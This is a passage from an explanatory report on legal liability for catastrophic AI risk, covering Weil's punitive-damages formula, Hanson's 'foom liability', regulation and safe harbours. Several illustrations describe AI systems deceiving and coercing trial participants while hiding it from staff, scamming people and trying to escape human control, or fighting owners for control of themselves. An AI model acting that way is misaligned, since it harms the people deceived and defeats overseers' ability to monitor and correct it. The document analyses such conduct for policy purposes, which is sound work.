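A company could lose at most the smaller of L and A, and it will often expect to lose less, because catastrophes, like smaller harms, can be hard to trace to the company that could have prevented them. Nobody has conclusively established where COVID-19 came from. If a terrorist made a virus with a chatbot's help, investigators might never identify the terrorist, let alone which chatbot had helped.

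Suppose there is a 50% chance that investigators can trace the $5 trillion harm to the developer, and a 40% chance that a court then holds it liable. If the developer loses money only when both happen, the harm would cost it $200 billion on average, rather than $1 trillion. The $10 billion precaution would then reduce its expected losses by $1 billion instead of $5 billion.

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who strongly supports free markets in most cases, explains why harm to outsiders gets harder to deal with as it spreads. A noisy bakery can bargain with its neighbours, perhaps by giving them free bread. It can't bargain with a whole city about air pollution, but a city government can make rules and measure whether the air gets cleaner. If the pollution is global, governments have to agree with one another. If the damage also comes decades later, politicians have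 less reason to act. The essay argues that extinction risk from AI has all of these problems, and that experts also disagree about whether the danger exists and when it would arrive.

Some harms are hard to sue over even when everyone knows who caused them. According to Lawfare, the general duty of care in accident law covers injuries to people and damage to property, with more limited duties for harms such as emotional distress and damage to reputation. A power cut that ruins a factory's machines is easy to describe as property damage, but a gradual loss of human control over important institutions is hard to describe as any of these harms, at least until it hurts someone.

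### Extinction

If everyone is dead, nobody can sue, so even a company worth $100 trillion would owe nothing. A common reply is that AI companies don't need the threat of lawsuits to avoid causing human extinction, because nobody would profit from it and their own customers, investors and executives would die.

Extinction would destroy the developer too, but a developer deciding whether to release a system faces only a chance of it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can make another $100 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If it cares only about money, it has a 99% chance of gaining $100 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, which is an average gain of $89 billion. The release remains profitable on average until the chance of extinction exceeds about 9%.

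Counting the executive's own life doesn't change this much. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million when deciding how much to spend to save one. At that rate, an executive would give up $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, but the release might raise the value of his shares by hundreds of times that. He may value his life much more highly than policymakers do, and he probably also cares about his family and other people. But as Weil told AXRP, destroying the world is far less bad for the person who does it than for everyone combined.

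AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes how somebody who cares about humanity could still risk deploying a dangerous model. In its example, a researcher can deploy the largest model yet or try to cancel it. She thinks models will become an existential threat at some size, but there is only a 1% chance that this model is dangerous. Cancelling the project would badly damage her career. For that to be worthwhile, she would have to value humanity's future around a hundred times as much as her career, but she values it less than ten times as much. She has even less reason to cancel if she expects a rival to build the same model anyway.

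Customers face a similar choice. AI Impacts imagines a person who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000, and who believes that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity. He dislikes this, but his choice makes almost no difference to it, so he hires the AI and saves $9,900. A developer responding to customer demand will therefore offer cheap AI lawyers, even if its customers share his worry.

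A reader of "Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers" objected that a chief executive decides where the company's money goes, whereas a researcher who quits may simply be replaced. A chief executive who values his survival and believes that superintelligent AI is both close and deadly would therefore have no reason to keep building it. The objection seems right for dangers that are large and that he believes in. In the example of the $100 billion release, a 20% chance of extinction would make going ahead a bad bet even for a company that cared only about money. So self-interest gives some protection against the most obvious dangers, but much less against a 1% chance of extinction, or a 20% chance that the executive thinks is 1%. People who think the chance is 20% may also be less likely to run AI companies.

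Attitudes to risk vary as well. In a set of slides, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, asks what one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. Under the standard assumption that every doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount, the answer is 33%. If each doubling matters less to people who are already rich, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because extra consumption is then worth little compared with staying alive. Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. If so, a founder could knowingly accept a risk that most of the people exposed to it would refuse.

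Most people might still accept a considerable risk if AI also cured diseases. Jones finds that even the cautious group would take a 25% chance of extinction if AI halved death rates, because it matters little to any one person whether he dies from cancer or from AI. This seriously challenges the idea that any extinction risk a company takes must be too large, but it concerns whether to develop AI at all. A person who would accept a 25% risk in exchange for a cure would still much prefer the cure with a 5% risk, and would pay for the lower risk.

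### What the public should spend

Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) addresses the question in its title. Gilson (2026) explains that the dangers Jones has in mind include someone using AI to make a virus that kills everyone, and a superintelligent system wiping out humanity by itself. Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. In an earlier version of the paper, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, mainly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

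Jones then values each life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP each year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. He also builds a fuller model, and in most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even without giving any weight to future generations.

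Removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth at most $10 billion to a developer worth $1 trillion. At $100,000 per person, it is worth $34 trillion to about 340 million Americans, or 3,400 times as much, not counting the rest of the world.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion in their 2023 paper *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use for other policies recommends spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. With Jones's value of a life, for example, reducing the chance of extinction by just a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion. They add that cost-benefit analysis avoids a problem with the common appeal to the enormous number of future lives at stake, which would also justify extreme sacrifices by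 people alive today.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, a higher figure than Jones's 1%. This holds even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes, which is near the bottom of the range among experts. But the calculation assumes that the spending would remove the danger entirely. Real safety spending might remove only part of it, or none if researchers don't know what to try. Jones's estimates also depend on how effective the spending is.

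Even his lower figure, one percent of American GDP, would be far too much for the developers to pay by themselves. It comes to about $300 billion a year, nearly a third of what Anthropic was worth in June.

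## The case for extending liability to catastrophic risk

A company bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay for the damage, so Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers pay earlier. If a system caused modest damage but could easily have caused far more, its developer would pay for the risk as well as the damage. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that developers be strictly liable for harm from advanced AI and that courts add punitive damages for the catastrophes the developers risked. Developers would also have to buy insurance before training or releasing a dangerous system, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. Harvard College (2026) listed a February talk by Weil on the same three measures, so he still seems to support them.

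He told AXRP that he wants a developer to be as cautious as it would be if it owned the world and stood to lose all of it. Such a developer would gladly wait six months for better safety tools if releasing its system today meant a one in a million chance of human extinction.

### Strict liability for dangerous AI

Weil thinks negligence law lets developers escape liability too easily. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines that OpenAI does all the usual training and testing before it releases a model, and someone then bypasses the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. OpenAI probably wouldn't be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because victims have to point to a well-established precaution the company failed to take. Courts also wouldn't usually ask whether it should have released the model at all.

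Weil thinks product liability wouldn't add much. Victims would usually have to argue that the model's design was defective, which means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. That is hard when nobody knows how to design a reliably safe system. The law is stricter about manufacturing defects, but for an AI model such a defect would be something like shipping a copy with the wrong weights, which isn't the kind of failure that worries him.

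He would therefore treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems with unpredictable abilities as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already covers explosives and wild animals. He thinks courts could add AI to it without departing far from existing law, but doesn't expect them to unless judges become much more worried about AI.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, opposes this step in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Strict liability doesn't usually apply to sellers of dangerous things, and as more companies build powerful models, frontier AI may become too common to qualify. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would be unwise, because a developer would pay for all the harm from its model while receiving only a small part of the benefit.

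Suppose a thousand people each pay a developer $10 for help finding flaws in a piece of software. The help is worth $1,000 each to 999 of them, who want to repair their own systems. The other person uses it to do $100,000 of damage to a stranger. Society is about $900,000 better off, but a strictly liable developer earns $10,000 and owes $100,000, so it will refuse to help any of them.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil answers that governments should subsidise useful AI directly instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. But a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision here, because the developer would still lose $90,000 by helping. As Ramakrishnan points out, only a subsidy for this kind of help would work, and no government could easily run a separate subsidy for each of a model's many uses.

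This argument is good against strict liability for everything an AI model does, but weaker against strict liability for a few extreme abilities, such as designing new pathogens, which hardly any customers need. Ramakrishnan thinks even that narrower rule would be hard to apply in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw takes the same skill whether one wants to repair it or exploit it. Mark Geistfeld, the reporter for an American project on civil liability for AI, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injuries so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect.

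### Paying for a catastrophe in advance

Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of a company that can't pay. Weil's solution builds on an argument by Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, about companies that often escape liability. If only one victim in four sues, and each who sues is fully compensated, the company pays for only a quarter of the harm it does. Courts could correct this by multiplying each award by four. Weil applies the same reasoning to catastrophes, for which nobody could ever collect damages.

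Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages. Weil reasons that the developer was lucky, because a system willing to deceive people might have behaved well until it had an opportunity to do something much worse.

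The size of the award should also depend on how likely the smaller accident was. Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident that does $100 million of damage. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. A court can make the developer pay for that risk only if the accident happens, so the punitive damages have to be $1 billion divided by the 1% chance of the accident, or $100 billion.

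These punitive damages could greatly change how much a developer would spend on reducing risk. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could halve both risks for $200 million. Without punitive damages, doing so would reduce its expected losses by only about $50 million, nearly all of it from the lower chance that a catastrophe destroys the company. With punitive damages, its expected losses would fall by another $500 million.

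Few companies could pay a $100 billion award, and Weil told AXRP in 2024 that the largest insurance policies seemed to be around $10 billion. But an award that bankrupts the developer still gives it a strong reason to be careful, because the developer is a hundred times more likely to face the accident that leads to the award than the catastrophe.

| What the developer is worth | Expected loss from the catastrophe itself | Expected punitive damages |
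|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 million | $100 million |
| $50 billion | $5 million | $500 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $1 billion |

A developer worth $10 billion would take into account about a tenth of the expected harm, up from a thousandth. This is a large improvement, though it still leaves out most of the harm.

"Your AI Breaks It?" uses the same arithmetic for a rule of thumb. If there are 1,000 "warning shots" (harmful but survivable incidents) for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss, or $10 trillion if insurance is limited to $10 billion. If there are ten warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover only $100 billion, which Weil agrees wouldn't be enough for the worst risks.

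Compulsory insurance would make developers more likely to be able to pay for the harm they cause. It would also give a more cautious insurer a say when a developer's executives dismiss the danger, and help to show which harms are uninsurable. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary compensation would cover harm up to that amount, and courts would count only larger disasters when setting punitive damages. *Foom Liability*, a response to Robin Hanson's similar proposal of the same name, suggests requiring the most ambitious AI companies to carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover.

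### The formula

One system may cause several kinds of accident and injure many people, so a court needs a way to divide the punitive damages among them. Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, $1 billion in the example above. The jury should estimate N as a reasonable person would have when the company trained or released the system, using what the company knew or should have known. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm. The last fraction compares how closely different accidents are related to the catastrophe, and equals 1 if there is only one kind of accident.

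Weil defines CT as the harm a developer should have expected, but he also suggests that courts could add up the harm its system has actually done. In the example, the expected compensable harm is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. CP/CT is then 100, and if the victims' damages come to $100 million, the formula gives the right award of $100 billion. If the court instead sets CT at the $100 million of harm actually done, CP/CT is 1 and the award is $1 billion. Since the accident is 1% likely, the developer then expects to pay $10 million for a risk that costs society $1 billion.

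Weil's drug trial example has this problem too. The jury divides $2 billion among the participants without asking how likely such an accident was, so the developer pays for the full risk only if an accident was certain. To charge the full amount, a court would have to estimate the chance of the accident as well as the chance of the catastrophe.

### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

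A developer that fears a $100 billion award might find a cheap way to prevent the accident without addressing the larger danger. For instance, it could train its system never to deceive people in drug trials but leave it just as likely to deceive them elsewhere. This would reduce the developer's risk of lawsuits while depriving everyone else of a useful warning. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this.

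He replies that awards should depend on how much the precautions that prevent the plaintiff's harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe. He measures this with an elasticity, EP in the formula. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10%, it is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

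Suppose the drug-trial system could cause two kinds of accident, each with a 1% chance of happening and $100 million of damage. It might deceive the participants, or it might confuse milligrams with micrograms. The elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the dosing error, for an average of 0.6. Under the formula, the developer would owe punitive damages of about $83 billion for the deception and $17 billion for the dosing error. It still expects to pay $1 billion in total, but it now has five times as much reason to prevent the deception as to prevent the dosing error.

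But the elasticities only divide up the total. If dosing errors were the only likely accidents, their elasticity would equal the average, and the formula would put the full $100 billion on each one, even though preventing them would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. N, the expected uncompensable harm, is what should discourage a developer from merely hiding the danger, because it falls only if the risk of catastrophe does.

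If a developer cuts the chance of an accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged, the award for each accident rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the developer still expects to pay $1 billion. If it instead makes both events ten times less likely, the award stays at $100 billion and its expected payment falls to $100 million. In theory, this is a very good answer to the objection.

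This answer depends on the company being able to pay. A developer worth $100 billion can't pay a $1 trillion award, so its expected payment falls to $100 million whether it reduces the danger or just prevents the accidents. It will presumably do whichever is cheaper. The answer also fails if courts set CT at the harm actually done, because the award then stays at $1 billion no matter how rare the accidents become.

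The proposal works worst against a system that gives no warning. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Weil that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil thinks there would often be cases in between. A system that cares only about finishing a clinical trial may not mind getting caught afterwards, and a more ambitious one might scam some people, then try to escape human control and fail. He adds that the proposal can work even if these accidents never happen, as long as developers think they are likely enough. But he admits he doesn't know how often small failures would come before large ones, and the answer may well differ for each kind of catastrophe.

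### What a court would have to decide

To award $100 billion, a jury would need a reason to believe that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000. Weil suggests that safety researchers list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each one how likely the system is to have the necessary abilities, and how likely it is to use them that way if it has them. If there is a 10% chance that it could carry out a devastating cyberattack and a 0.1% chance that it would do so if it could, the risk of such an attack is 1 in 10,000. Adding up these risks gives a minimum for the total, because the researchers will have missed some ways the system could cause a catastrophe.

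Juries would probably struggle to arrive at a number like 0.1%. If the true figure were 1%, the award should be $1 trillion, and if it were 0.01%, $10 billion. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other trials. He argues that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased, since developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. He also points out that regulators have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong.

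Both replies are only partly convincing. Errors don't average out if the developer can't pay the larger awards. If juries were equally likely to award $10 billion and $190 billion, the average award would be $100 billion, but a developer worth $100 billion would pay only $55 billion on average. A regulator can also require a company to test for a dangerous ability without deciding whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but the punitive award would differ a hundredfold between those two estimates.

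The proposal could also discourage companies from studying the risk. Ramakrishnan warns that any liability for AI may have this effect, and it would be especially strong if damages rose with the estimated chance of a catastrophe. A memo from a developer's own staff putting the chance at 1 in 10,000 would greatly help the plaintiffs. Weil's standard also covers what the company should have known, so ignorance wouldn't be a complete defence. But a plaintiff would find it much easier to quote the memo than to prove what the company would have learned if it had studied the risk.

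American courts have other reasons to refuse. They traditionally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, and a developer that took every standard precaution has shown neither. Weil would drop this requirement, but he told AXRP that courts probably won't, since they haven't followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice either. He suspects that many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way to express disapproval, which makes little sense against a careful company.

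The US Supreme Court also limits punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages. It said that few awards far above single-digit multiples of the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the $100 billion award is 1,000 times. If a court cut the $100 billion award to nine times the compensation, the developer would owe $900 million. Its expected payment would be $9 million, less than 1% of the expected cost of the catastrophe.

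The Court has occasionally accepted much higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensatory damages, and several justices thought it reasonable to consider how much harm the defendant's scheme would have done if it had succeeded. That reasoning supports Weil's proposal, because his awards also depend on harm that didn't happen. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a problem for the proposal, because the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside any lawsuit over a drug trial.

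Weil thinks legislation is the most likely route. A state could abolish the malice requirement by statute, which would also warn developers before the first accident and so might satisfy some of the Supreme Court's concerns about fairness. Courts, by contrast, can announce a rule only when a case reaches them, which may be too late if AI improves very quickly. But a state statute can't override the Constitution, so the Supreme Court would still decide how large the awards can be.

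Even if every court applied the formula perfectly, it would not cover all of the risk. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model from which Chinese companies learn enough to catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a system that causes harm. Meta has made the harm more likely, but nobody could plausibly sue it.

### Hanson's foom liability

Robin Hanson proposed something similar before Weil, in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, its values change without its owners noticing, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. Hanson considers this unlikely, but he looks for a policy that would help a lot if he is wrong and do little harm if he is right. Because the scenario requires so many things to go wrong at once, he expects many near misses for every complete disaster. If the owners of AI systems had to pay heavily for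 near misses, they would also work to avoid the disaster.

He would calculate the damages owed, D, as

D = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero, so even a nearly harmless incident costs something, and F is a number greater than 1. Hanson leaves M and F for policymakers to choose. The exponent n is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked on a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, stole other people's property, or was negligently monitored by its owners.

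Suppose M is $10 million and F is 2. In Weil's drug trial, H is also $10 million, and the system acted as an agent and deceived people. If its owners also monitored it carelessly, three of the eight conditions are met, so n is 3 and they owe $160 million. If all eight were met, they would owe $5.1 billion.

Both proposals combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and impose the highest damages for accidents that resemble a catastrophe. Weil would put part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety, and Hanson would spread most of the award among a much wider group than the victims. Limiting what victims keep seems sensible, since a $20 million award for a $100,000 injury could make people want to be injured.

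Hanson's and Weil's proposals differ mainly in what juries would have to decide. Hanson told Weil that he wanted a set formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. A jury would only have to count how many of eight conditions were met, and would never need to estimate the chance of human extinction. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary because it gives all eight conditions equal weight. Many of them are also matters of degree, so juries would still have to decide whether a system was "sorta kinda self-improving". He would rather have a rough estimate of the actual risk than a precise count of conditions only loosely related to it.

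Hanson's list also suits only one kind of catastrophe. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a virus and the virus failed to spread, few of the eight conditions would apply, so the developer would owe little more than ordinary compensation. Weil's formula could cover this near miss, because N includes the risk of misuse. But Hanson's formula would be easier to write into a statute. Weil would be happy for legislators to adopt a simple formula that followed the real risk closely, but he doesn't think anyone has found one yet.

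Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, said he could see foom liability "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide, which is a demanding condition. Weil worries that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and he would like treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

### What legislatures have taken up

Legislators have so far shown more interest in harm from chatbots than in catastrophes. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article finds that negligence is still the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, and that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. He lists several bills and new laws that would change the rules, mostly in response to cases such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let people sue developers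 under rules based on product liability. California has passed a law that bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

A 2025 Michigan bill comes closest to Weil's remedy, since it would let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue for punitive damages. But as Ramakrishnan describes it, the bill concerns injuries the children have suffered, whereas Weil would also make the company pay for a disaster that never happened.

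## The case for safety rules set in advance, and for limiting liability

Liability, even in Weil's version, makes a company pay only after an accident. A regulator can order a developer to test a model or add a safeguard before release, and can punish one that disobeys even if the model never hurts anyone.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that societies choose between them fairly sensibly, leaving most ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. Frontier AI is hard to classify this way because one model can cause both kinds of harm.

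### Shavell's comparison applied to AI

Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability over rules set in advance. A developer knows far more than a government about how its model works and what each safeguard would cost, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. A regulator that knows less may require useless tests or overlook necessary ones. But governments know some things that developers don't, such as which weapons terrorists are trying to build, and a regulator that sees every company's test results may notice a danger that no single company would.

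Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to favour regulation, because the fine for skipping a precaution can be much smaller than the harm that might follow. Under strict liability, the $1 trillion developer that might do $5 trillion of damage was $5 billion better off without the $10 billion precaution. If inspectors had an even chance of catching the omission, any fine above $10 billion would make the precaution worthwhile for the developer. It could pay a fine of about that size, but not $5 trillion in damages.

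Regulation also has an advantage over liability for many AI harms, because victims may never learn that AI was involved and so may not sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they consider the full amount unfair. A developer may therefore owe less than the full cost of the harm even when it could afford to pay.

The running costs of liability and regulation are harder to compare. Shavell cites estimates that accident lawsuits use up a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. But society pays these costs only when somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. That is a good argument against inspecting every driver, but a weak one for frontier developers, because there are only a handful to inspect. Inspections costing $200 million a year would break even if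 they cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000.

So regulation is mostly better than liability for preventing catastrophes, but liability is better when a chatbot gives a business's customers the wrong prices, because the business will notice, knows whom to blame and can expect the developer to be able to pay.

Governments can also combine safety rules with liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that this generally works better than either alone, because regulators lack information and companies don't expect to pay for all the harm they do. Suppose, for example, that one developer could do $200 million of harm and another could do $2 billion. Each has a 10% chance of doing so if it spends nothing on safety, and every $5 million it spends halves that chance. The regulator can't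 tell which developer is which. Both developers are strictly liable but expect to pay for only half the harm, because some victims won't sue.

| Policy | Spending by the less dangerous developer | Spending by the more dangerous developer | Average spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $2.4 million | $19.0 million | $25.1 million |
| Regulation alone | $19.7 million | $19.7 million | $26.9 million |
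| Liability and a required minimum | $7.4 million | $19.0 million | $24.0 million |
| The best amount for each | $7.4 million | $24.0 million | $22.9 million |

Without liability, the regulator has to set the same safety spending requirement for both developers, which is far too high for the less dangerous one and too low for the other. With liability, it can require $7.4 million from each, and the threat of lawsuits will push the more dangerous developer to spend more. But if developers expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm, the best policy is to require $19.7 million from each, and liability adds nothing. Catastrophes are closer to this last case, because a company could pay for only a small part of the damage.

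### Which should do most of the work

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that a government forced to choose between regulation and liability for frontier AI should probably choose regulation. When they wrote in 2024, the United States had almost no such regulation, and they weren't sure Congress would pass an adequate law. They wanted liability to fill the gap in the meantime.

They would also keep liability once regulation is in place. Courts can judge each case on its facts when a regulator's rules have fallen behind the technology, and companies would find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than one agency. Liability also strengthens the rules, because courts treat breaking them as strong evidence of negligence. Obeying the rules usually doesn't prove that a company was careful, so companies still have some reason to do more than the rules require.

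Supporters of safety rules set in advance give slowness as one reason not to rely on liability alone. A lawsuit can take years or decades, and the parties settle most cases before a judge can clarify the law. Another reason is that liability depends on each company's own estimate of the danger, so the company that most underestimates it will be the keenest to go ahead. Suppose ten developers could each earn $50 million by releasing similar models, and each model has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm from each model is $100 million, so none of them should be released. But a developer that mistakenly puts the chance at 0.1% expects to owe only $10 million, and releases its model. A rule would require the same precautions from every developer, including the most optimistic one.

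Weil replies that liability should be the main tool and regulation should fill the gaps. A regulator has to work out which precautions are worth their cost, whereas strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause and so gives them a strong reason to find the best precautions themselves. Weil expects them to adopt any clearly worthwhile safety practice without being required to. He thinks regulators are good at enforcing established practices but bad at making companies look for new ones, which is a serious weakness when nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. In his view, no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could ensure safety.

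He also points out that a jury decides later than a regulator, after a failure has revealed something about the system's dangers. To address slow courts and overconfident developers, he proposes early legislation and compulsory insurance. A developer could deploy its system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. He admits that this is partly regulation.

Weil is right that a regulator can't specify how to make AI safe, but it can still require a company to test for dangerous abilities, protect its model from theft and delay a release when the tests go badly. His own proposal also requires officials to know a good deal. Somebody has to decide how much insurance each level of capability calls for, and a court has to estimate the risk of catastrophe before it can award the punitive damages he proposes.

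The two sides are fairly close in practice. Weil accepts that liability can't deal with election interference, and that some regulation may be necessary against hackers working for foreign governments, because a company may be unable to keep them out no matter how much it would owe. The two sides differ more over the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 federal law that makes nuclear power companies buy insurance and limits what they owe beyond it. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite it as an example of a legislature redesigning liability for a dangerous industry. Weil thinks such a limit would be a mistake for AI, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe and a regulator can require it, while AI developers still have to find out how to make their systems safe. He wants developers to bear the risk until they do.

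### The case for narrower liability

Dean Ball worries that lawsuits could stop companies from offering useful products. His essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media as examples of innovations that had some legal protection from lawsuits. Makers of ordinary software have had similar protection because they disclaim liability in the long contracts that users accept. Courts threw out such disclaimers for physical products decades ago. Ball credits software with much of America's recent growth and fears that liability could bring this "to a dramatic halt". His examples show that protection can accompany innovation, but cars and airliners also became widespread in America while people could sue their makers.

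Ball considers the current legal position the riskiest option for developers. Judges could extend strict liability to AI without any legislature voting for it, much as they did for manufactured goods. He would rather have a developer and its business customers agree in advance who pays for foreseeable failures. AI systems could negotiate the contracts quickly, offering generous cover to a florist and less to a hospital, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In return for taking part, AI companies would receive protection against accident claims.

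Several of Ball's readers objected that a bystander has no contract with the developer. Ball replied in the comments on Hyperdimensional that contracts can provide for some harm to outsiders, and that he suspects harm to complete bystanders is fairly rare. But a customer has little reason to pay for a clause that protects strangers unless those strangers could sue the customer. A hospital, for example, would want the AI company to cover injuries to patients because patients can sue hospitals. Ball's contracts would therefore work best if ordinary liability still applied to customers.

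He agrees that contracts probably wouldn't cover catastrophes. He doubts that liability does much to prevent them either, because managers tend to ignore such extreme risks instead of spending money on them. He suggests collective insurance for these risks, as in the nuclear industry, or one of two compromises with technical standards aimed at catastrophic risk. In one, developers would accept a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration in exchange for limited or no liability. In the other, companies that followed the industry's best practices would be shielded from some liability, an arrangement known as a safe harbour.

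Under current law, following best practices helps a company's defence, but a jury can still find it careless. One of Ball's critics argued that a safe harbour would let an industry with an obvious financial interest define its own duty of care. Ball's later plan partly addresses this objection. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, private organisations would compete to set standards, but each would need a government licence. OpenAI later hired Ball as its head of strategic futures, in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

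Developers also want one national standard. Each state has its own accident law, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI misuse as they already differ over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. A developer that releases the same model everywhere could take precautions that are adequate in one state and negligent in another. The complaint is reasonable, but it isn't by itself an argument for less liability, because a national standard could be strict or lenient.

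### What a safe harbour does to safety spending

In the basic model, a safe harbour works like negligence with the standard of care fixed in advance. The developer in the earlier example could do $2 billion of harm, and the best amount for it to spend on safety is $24 million. If the law shields any company that spends that much on the right precautions, the developer will spend it. If the threshold is only $5 million and damages are its only concern, the developer will spend $5 million, and the chance of harm will be 5% instead of 0.36%.

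Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that even liability shields with sensible conditions would give companies less reason to do more than the conditions required, and that safety practices might stop improving while researchers still have a lot to learn.

The conditions of a voluntary safe harbour can't be too expensive either, because developers can decline them. Without the safe harbour, a strictly liable developer that expects to pay in full for any harm would spend $24 million and expect to lose another $7.2 million in damages, so it would refuse conditions that cost more than $31.2 million. A developer that never expects to lose a lawsuit would pay nothing for protection. A voluntary safe harbour can therefore have demanding conditions only if developers face a real threat of liability without it.

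### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill in Illinois that would have created such a shield for some of the worst harms AI could do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually known as SB 3444, applied to "critical harms". These were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, if a frontier model caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways:

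- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it, where the crime requires intent, recklessness or negligence (helping or encouraging such a crime also counted)

A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or more than $100 million worth of computing.

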